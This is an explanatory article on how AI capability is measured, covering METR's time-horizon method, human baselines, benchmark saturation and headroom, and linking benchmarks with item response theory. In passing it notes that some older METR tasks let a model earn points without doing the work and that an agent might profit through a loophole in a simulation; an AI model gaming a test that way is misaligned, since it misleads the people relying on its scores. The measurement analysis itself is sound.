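| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
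| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing share trades, aiming for a 30-fold gain |

A human baseline is a measurement of how long skilled people take to do a task, made by timing them as they attempt it. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. A time that is half the mean and a time that is twice the mean cancel out, as they do here.

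METR then runs each model about six times on every task and records whether each run succeeded. Finally, it fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length. The fit uses the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds can take any value, whereas a straight line fitted to the chance itself would eventually predict values above 100% or below zero. A 50% chance has log-odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, an 80% chance has ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a 20% chance has −1.39.

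The method assumes that a model's log-odds fall by the same amount each time the task gets twice as long:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which is the log-odds of success lost each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Plotting p against the logarithm of t gives an S-shaped logistic curve.

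For each model, METR picks the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so 16 variants of the same puzzle together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula then gives:

| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
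| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon of four hours. Four hours divided by 2^2.31 is about 48 minutes, or a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio METR found in its first results.

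By the same calculation, this model's 99% horizon would be about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer completely.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

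Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every four months, which roughly agrees with METR's estimate, although the tasks changed in between. The 27-hour figure is also less reliable than the 50-minute one. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates rather than measurements.

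A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent spends on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, than doing 27 separate one-hour jobs in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

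A 50% chance of success is an average over tasks, many of which a model either always completes or always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. For 83% of pairs of model and task, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if each run had been an independent draw from the fitted curve.

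This makes the models more dependable than the curve suggests. In the four-hour example, if runs were independent, four runs would all succeed half the time only on tasks of roughly 35 minutes, about a seventh as long. In METR's actual runs, requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

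### What the curve cannot show about long tasks

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success might fall on longer tasks because an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and a model with a four-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes rather than 48. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. Ord concluded that agents' risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

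Zhao shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion, because the risk of failure also differs between tasks. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but high for some tasks and low for others. The model will fail nearly all the long high-risk tasks, so its successes on long tasks will come mostly from the low-risk ones. Its success rate will then fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if the model became more reliable the longer it worked. Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, the same curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during the task.

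Zhao then tested two open models on a task whose steps a program could check one by one. When he asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell in all four experiments. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's tasks, but the result is evidence against treating a long task as a short one with more steps added.

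*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". A curve based on a constant risk of failure gave almost the same ranking of models. Both curves summarise results within the range of task lengths tested, which is no reason to expect the same shape for tasks that take people a month.

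### Whose hours, and how accurately measured

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits the people it times mainly through its staff's professional networks. Candidates need either a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must also pass a qualification task. METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tries the same task. METR says this pay structure pushes its estimates towards the shortest time people need.

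Lack of context, by contrast, makes the measured times longer. The people being timed have never seen the code before, while an employee doing the same repair may have worked on it for years. When METR had outside contractors and its own maintainers fix issues in its software, the contractors took five to 18 times as long. A fix that took a contractor an hour would therefore take a maintainer about three to 12 minutes. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in their ordinary work.

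Many attempts at the tasks also fail. In METR's original study, only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, which can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose two people finish in two and eight hours and a third gives up after ten. The geometric mean of the two successes is four hours. If the third person would have needed at least ten hours to finish, the mean for all three is at least (2 × 8 × 10)^(1/3), or 5.4 hours.

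METR has no usable human baseline for 29% of the current tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer long tasks and that their times are more often guessed, so the estimates for the best models are the noisiest.

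In November 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong reanalysed the data to see how much these errors matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about human times | Margins of error on horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
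| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

The doubling time is stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If the true human times were all 2.3 times the estimates, every model's true horizon would also be 2.3 times its estimate. A rise from one hour to 16 would become a rise from 2.3 hours to 37, which is still four doublings.

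An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, a task that METR lists at 16 hours might take a typical baseliner 32. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 16 over 16 months, a doubling every four months. Correcting the final horizon to 32 hours would give five doublings in the same period, or one every 3.2 months, so the trend would be faster than METR reports. Estimated task times could distort the trend in either direction, and this is a bigger worry now that most times for the newest tasks are estimates.

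### How much depends on the shape of the curve

METR reviewed its own modelling choices in March 2026, after finding that a setting in its software had made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models further but raised their 80% horizons:

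| Alternative | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correct for noise in human times | About 30% lower (0% to 60%) | About 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Treat every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10% to 15% lower | Little change |

Correcting for noise in the recorded times lowers the estimated horizon because of a selection effect. If some times are too long by chance and others too short, the tasks with the longest recorded times will include many of the overestimates. The strongest models then get credit for solving tasks that are shorter than they look. This correction partly offsets the increase that ErnestScribbler found from counting failed human attempts, so current horizon estimates could be either too high or too low overall.

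When horizons are estimated with a logistic curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall even though its results improve. In one experiment, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and such failures are almost impossible under a steep logistic curve. The best fit to the real results was therefore a shallow curve, which also declines slowly on long tasks and so reaches 50% only at a very long task length. With those failures changed to passes, a steeper curve fitted better.

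A handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 40% lower without the tasks that METR had made public, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of error overall, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction, and includes this error in its published margins.

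METR also found that predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved when all models shared a single slope. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, took that version as their starting point and questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it, and fitted it to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models:

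ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

The number a is the model's ability, and the function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method is the special case in which f is a straight line.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task was on average barely harder for the tested models than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks and predicted the models' results on them, the spline did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The estimated horizons changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new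 estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error.

This weakens the claim that every doubling on the chart is an equal amount of progress, but it matters less for using the chart to see which models are better and by roughly how much. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, a, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's original horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. The straight line seems to average out the flat stretch, because a model's ability depends on its results across all the tasks. So METR's points may be in about the right places even where the minutes on the axis are wrong.

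GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and the leading models have long since passed 30 minutes, so this flat stretch no longer affects them. But nobody knows where the next one is. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a modest improvement in the models could raise the horizon sharply, whereas a steep rise in difficulty would make it stall.

### When longer work is not harder for AI

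The method works only if human time predicts whether a model will succeed. It predicts this well overall on METR's software tasks, but METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A question about a two-hour film may take a person two hours because they have to watch the film, even though the answer can be obvious once the right scene appears. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

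The Remote Labor Index is the most serious exception for readers interested in paid work, because AI's success rate on its projects does not fall as human time rises. If a system completes about 16% of projects whatever their length, the logistic curve is flat and never reaches 50%, so the system has no 50% time horizon. If success rose slightly with length, the formula could produce a horizon, but it would mean that the system succeeded more than half the time on projects longer than the horizon and less than half the time on shorter ones.

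Some of this may be due to the data. The recorded hours are self-reported and incomplete, and even the 16.1% result from July 2026 amounts to fewer than 40 successes.

The mix of work is probably a larger part of the explanation. METR's tasks come from a few related technical fields and are done almost entirely through text and code. The Remote Labor Index combines animation, architecture, audio and games. An animator might spend a week drawing scenes that an agent can generate in an hour, while the same agent might fail at a short correction to a 3D model because it can't operate the software properly. Across such different work, hours reflect the kind of work more than how hard it is for AI. Within a single field, such as video editing, longer projects might still be harder, but 240 projects spread over 23 categories are too few to test that well.

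GDPval falls in between. Its tasks come from many occupations, yet models did worse as the tasks got longer, perhaps because detailed prompts and similar deliverables keep the other sources of difficulty more constant. Human time can therefore be a useful measure of difficulty outside software, but a forecaster needs to check that success falls with human time before converting a benchmark's scores into hours. For the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate is the better number to follow.

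### Task realism

Critics of METR's chart mostly object to what people conclude from it. Transformer writes that posts sharing the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's tasks give limited support for that conclusion because most real work is messier. None of the tasks scored above 8 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

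Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the two companies. Faisal reports that Naam's 80% horizons for that work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

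The gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably doesn't all come from models doing worse at real work. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that conversion adds error. The companies' figures may also be based on the hours of employees who know the code, and METR's on the hours of people who don't. If so, the five-to-18-fold difference between maintainers and contractors could account for a good part of the 33-fold gap.

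An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Some requests at work are impossible, or so unclear that nobody could satisfy them. If 15% of the tasks given to the model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 are like this, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85). A 94% chance has log-odds of 2.77, exactly twice those of an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to about ten. The lower success rate is what matters to an employer planning work, but it is partly due to the requests, and a person given the same requests would fail some of them too.

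METR accepts much of the critics' argument. It calls its tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But METR still defends the trend, which was similar on its messier and cleaner tasks. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different absolute levels. If horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor of 33, they lag by about five doublings, or some 18 months at the recent pace.

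The dispute therefore depends on whether the factor is constant. Naam reports that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. If that continues, METR's defence fails for this kind of work, and a forecast based on clean tasks will get the pace wrong as well as the level. But four months at one company is a short record. Employees may also give the models harder requests as they improve, which would keep the measured horizon down even as the models became more useful.

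METR has started to test work that a program can't score. In one of the new tasks, models design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judge the designs. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR judged none of the designs good enough to use, and it has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them.

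## Keeping room at the top as models improve

METR moved to longer and messier tasks because the best models were passing most of its old ones. Any benchmark that models keep improving on will eventually need a similar change. Its builders can write harder tasks, keep some tasks private or mark more strictly, but each option costs money or makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Why scores near 0% or 100% carry little information

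A task reveals most about a model when the model has an even chance of passing it. If a model passes nearly everything, one more pass adds very little. Suppose a benchmark has n equally hard tasks and a model passes each with probability p. The log-odds of success then measure the model's ability, and the standard error of that measurement (the typical size of its random error) is about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

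| Pass rate | Standard error with 100 tasks, in log-odds | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.71 | 1,276 |

A single result also changes a model's log-odds much more near the top. On a 100-task benchmark, one extra failure lowers the log-odds by 0.04 if the score drops from 50% to 49%, but by 0.42 if it drops from 98% to 97%. The formula is symmetrical, so a score of 2% is as uninformative as one of 98%.

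The Remote Labor Index started near the bottom of its scale, with a first top score of 2.5%, or six successes in 240 projects. The 95% interval for that score runs from roughly 1% to 5%. The later score of 16.1% is about 2.0 higher in log-odds, but the uncertainty range for that gain runs from 1.1 to 2.9, mostly because the first score was so imprecise. AI clearly got better at these projects, but the fastest pace in that range is nearly three times the slowest, and a forecaster can't narrow it further from these two scores.

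Most benchmarks, including METR's, mix easy and hard tasks so that weak and strong models each have some tasks they pass about half the time. But only the hardest tasks are much use for measuring the strongest model, and a benchmark may have very few of them.

### METR's three task sets

METR's original set of 170 tasks, from March 2025, had only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the first expansion, in January 2026, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. That left 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others let a model earn points without doing the work. The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times.

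This improvement lasted a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The interval is lopsided because the model succeeded often enough to rule out a short horizon but failed too rarely to rule out a long one. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours. In its report for December to February, METR called the expanded set "now nearly saturated".

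A saturated test puts a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. AI companies need an upper bound when they argue that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a member of METR's staff, describes how Anthropic's tests stopped providing one. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that had ruled out a higher risk level for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

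METR still listed the January set as current in August. The replacement that Kinniment and colleagues described came out in November, about nine months after the old set had little room left to measure better models. It has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people on one of the judgement tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments.

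### What longer tasks cost

Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to find four free weeks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, or 3,200 hours in total, at over $1 million. At METR's usual rates of $50 to $100 an hour, wages would come to $160,000 to $320,000, so the higher figure presumably allows for expensive specialists, failed attempts and administration.

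If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, tasks have to become about ten times longer each year to keep up, and the cost of timing the same number of people on them also rises about tenfold each year. During the four weeks that one person spends on a 160-hour task, the best horizon grows by about a fifth. The post warns that a new benchmark may be saturated before it is finished.

METR has mostly avoided these costs by estimating how long people would take, which makes its time horizons less reliable. Only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set had measured human times.

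Longer tasks may also not be much harder. Cotra points out that a team can easily split up a project that would take one person a month, but can't usefully split up an hour of debugging. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that consistently completes 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, and writing 800-hour tasks would add little headroom. She doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would leave out work that people can do in parallel.

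### Tiers and stricter marking

A benchmark can start with some headroom if it includes tasks that no current model can do. Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam into three tiers. In the first results, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 38.1% of the 67 "Near-Term" tasks, 22.7% of the 55 "Full-Spectrum" tasks (which cover every subfield), and none of the 38 "Last-Exam" tasks.

The hardest tier leaves plenty of room for improvement, but initially no set-up passed more than one task. A model that passes none of 38 tasks could still have a true pass rate of up to about 8%, so early progress there would be hard to see. Partial credit helps by showing differences between models that pass nothing. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI both passed no tasks in this tier, but their average scores were 11.2 and 0.9 out of 100. The tier also has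 only a quarter as many tasks as the full public set, which doubles the standard error at any given pass rate.

Builders can get more headroom without writing new tasks by running each task several times and requiring the model to pass every time. In the original APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts. When Bennett and colleagues released version 1.1, the best score was 68.6% on a single attempt and 56.3% on all four attempts. Most employers would care about the stricter figure. The extra headroom is limited, though, since the best model already scores 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, where Kelly and colleagues required 16 correct answers out of 16.

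### Private tasks and rotation

Sun and colleagues published 150 of the 1,490 task instances in Agents' Last Exam and kept 1,017 private; the rest still need a final check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a rotation about every six months that makes private tasks public and removes old public ones. At 150 tasks per rotation, the private pool would last about three and a half years without new contributions. The official ranking is meant to be based on tasks that are still private, but the results published for version 1.1 come from 122 public tasks.

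Mercor's extended versions of two public benchmarks suggest how much fresh tasks can matter. One of them, BrowseComp, tests whether agents can find obscure information online. The five models that Mercor lists scored between 83% and 89% on the original but between 47% and 73% on the extended version, which has newly written tasks. Their order also changed, and Sonnet 5.5 moved from third to first. The new tasks may be harder, but some of the drop could also come from models having seen the old tasks or close copies of them, because some models lost much more than others. Sonnet 5.5 lost 14 points, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 38.

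One drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't check them for faults the builders may have missed. Engineers screened every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI's later audit still found many flawed ones. Each run of a closed model also sends the tasks to the company's servers, so the organisers have to trust the company not to train on them. And a private pool protects only against memorised answers, so scores will still rise if models get better at the work itself.

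### Adding tasks without breaking the series

New tasks can change a score even if the model stays the same. A model that passes 80 of 100 tasks scores 80%. If the builder adds 50 harder tasks and the model passes 10 of them, its score falls to 60%. Builders can measure this effect by running the same models on the old and new versions. Statistical methods for linking the two versions also need results from models run on both.

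METR did this in January 2026. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The models that appear in both series had not changed, so a forecaster who saw only the two doubling times could easily mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

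METR had also switched to new testing software, and it measured the effect of the switch separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse with the new software, but the switch accounted for a fairly small share of the overall change.

Some tests have no maximum score, so they don't saturate in the usual way and don't need to be replaced. One reader commenting on *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests simulated businesses, in which an agent can always do better. The scores would be hard to interpret, though. An agent that doubles its simulated profit wouldn't necessarily do twice as much work that a client would accept, and it might have made the profit through a loophole in the simulation. Another reader suggests problems that nobody has solved. Several models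 can attempt a new batch at the same time, but once someone publishes a solution, later models may have trained on it, so testing them on the same problems wouldn't be fair.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

The quickest way to make a benchmark harder is to keep only the tasks that current models fail, but this makes those models' scores too low. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. A builder runs it once and keeps the 500 or so tasks it fails. The model scores zero on this new set by construction, but it would pass about half of the tasks if run again. Real models are more consistent, so their scores rise less on a second run, but this effect can still account for some of the apparent progress after a benchmark's launch.

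Selection also favours models that were not used in it. In Vidgen and colleagues' launch results for APEX-Agents, the three models that experts had used to make the tasks harder (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) scored 18.3% or 18.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the experts had not used, scored 24.0% and 23.0%.

Selection would produce that result, but there are other explanations. GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was also outside the pool, yet it scored only 15.2%. Forecasters can avoid the problem by measuring growth only among models that weren't used in the selection. Builders can avoid it by choosing tasks based on how long they take people, whether or not current models pass them.

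### Faulty tasks and the true ceiling

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass and a model passes 80% of the other 950. A builder who keeps only the failed tasks is left with 190 sound tasks and 50 impossible ones. The share of impossible tasks rises from 5% to 21%, and no model can score above about 79% on the new set.

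A lower ceiling can make steady progress look like a stall. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 materially flawed tasks among 500. If models passed none of these, a reported score of 80.9% means that the best model passed 96.8% of the sound tasks:

| SWE-bench Verified | Top score at the start | Top score six months later | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 74.9% | 80.9% | 0.35 |
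| The 418 other tasks | 89.6% | 96.8% | 1.25 |

The corrected gain is more than three times as large. It is an upper estimate, since models passed some of the flawed tasks, and part of the gain came from memorization because of contamination. By the time OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, improvements in ability could hardly raise the score any further.

Repairing faulty tasks raises the highest score agents can reach, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in its command-line benchmark, and most of the agents it compared then scored higher. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%.

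Grading errors lower the ceiling in the same way. For APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues trained their automated judge to reject hedged answers. On a test sample, the share of correct items it wrongly rejected rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. The original tasks had about four criteria each, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. If the judge wrongly rejected 8% of correct items at random, a flawless agent would pass only 72% of such tasks (0.92⁴). Agents have already scored higher than that, so the errors must be rarer in ordinary use or fall mostly on the same tasks. But they probably lower the best agents' scores by a few points.

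### How long the headroom has lasted

Benchmarks now go out of date within months. In its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis already lists the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 as one of 14 "legacy" tests. It uses version 4.0 in its main index, where it has also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a version called HLE-Diamond.

The work benchmarks have used up their headroom at different speeds. The last column assumes that the highest possible score is 100%.

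| Benchmark | Top score at launch | Later top score | Headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (late September 2026) | 68% |
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | About 74% (spring 2026) | About 50% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | 29% |

The figure for APEX-Agents combines scores from two versions of the benchmark. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks in version 1.1 raised scores overall, so some of the rise from 24.0% came from the new version rather than from better models. But the top score on version 1.1 alone rose from 68.6% to 75.5% in about three weeks and has since reached 82.4%. Differences among the top models are also becoming hard to measure. In late September, Sonnet 5.5 led Opus 5.5 by two points, with a margin of error of nearly five points on each score.

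GDPval probably has less headroom left than the table suggests. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons, and OpenAI reports that this rate had more than tripled by the release of GPT-5 in summer 2025. The experts who judge the work also often disagree, which lowers the highest score a model can reach. If they pick the wrong winner 18% of the time and there are no ties, a model whose work was always better would score 82%. A model that scored 74% would have done better work in about 87% of comparisons. Experts agree more when one deliverable is plainly better, so the highest possible score is probably somewhat above 82%.

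Two models scored higher on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam than on the first version. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 38.2% on the first version, according to Snorkel AI's archived results, and 43.4% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra in Codex went from 34.2% to 42.6%. If the change of version raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by a similar amount, its leading 45.9% on version 1.1 would have been roughly 38% to 41% on the first version. The gain since June, measured on the same version, would then be about 14 to 17 points rather than 22.

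More than half the tasks in version 1.1 remain unsolved, but agents often come close. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4%, which means it earned about 58% of the available credit on the tasks it failed. If small mistakes account for much of the missing credit, the pass rate could rise quickly.

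## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and the best model in April 2026 scored 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores are almost equal, but the second test is far harder, so the second model was far more capable. Most benchmarks distinguish between leading models for only a year or two. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to combine results from several tests, which means working out how much harder one test is than another.

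### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Psychologists faced the same problem with exams. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, they developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. In its simplest form, a model's chance of success p depends only on its ability a minus the task's difficulty d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. A program estimates every a and d together by finding the values that best fit all the results, so a task gets a high difficulty if able models fail it, and a model gets a high ability if it passes difficult tasks.

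METR's time horizon formula has nearly the same form. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the main difference is that METR ties a task's difficulty to something outside the test, the time a person needs to complete the task.

### Linking two benchmarks through one model

Suppose researchers tested models A and B on an old benchmark, and models B and C on a new one. The scores in this example are invented, and the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard.

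| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | Not tested |
| B | 73% | 12% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

1. The zero point is arbitrary, so set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0.
2. A's score of 27% has log-odds of −1, so A's ability is −1. B's 73% has log-odds of 1, so B's ability is 1.
3. B's score of 12% on the new benchmark has log-odds of −2. The new benchmark is therefore two units above B's ability, and its difficulty is 3.
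4. C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so C's ability is also 3.

C is two units stronger than B, the same as B's lead over A, even though C's 50% on the new benchmark is lower than B's 73% on the old one. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for C on the old benchmark and about 2% for A on the new one.

The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B's score of 12% on the new benchmark. If B had scored 18%, through luck or because it had seen some of the questions in training, the new benchmark's difficulty and C's ability would both be estimated at 2.5. The estimated gain from B to C would shrink by a quarter, and the ability estimates for all other models tested only on the new benchmark would also fall by half a unit.

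The example also assumes that a unit of ability has the same effect on both tests. If each unit changed the log-odds on the new benchmark by two instead of one, C's estimated ability would be 2, and the gain from B to C would be half as large. With only one shared model, we can't tell which assumption is right. Testing A on the new benchmark would hardly help, because its score would be close to zero either way, about 2% in one case and 0.2% in the other. Linking the tests reliably requires several shared models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both.

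Shared tasks can put two benchmarks on one scale, just as shared models can. If two benchmarks have some tasks in common, the results on those tasks show how the models tested on one compare with the models tested on the other. For example, most of the tasks in METR's first task set are also in its second.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method to combine whole benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch lists 41 benchmarks in the index. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

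The fitted equation adds a slope k for each benchmark, with s as the model's expected score:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k × (a − d)

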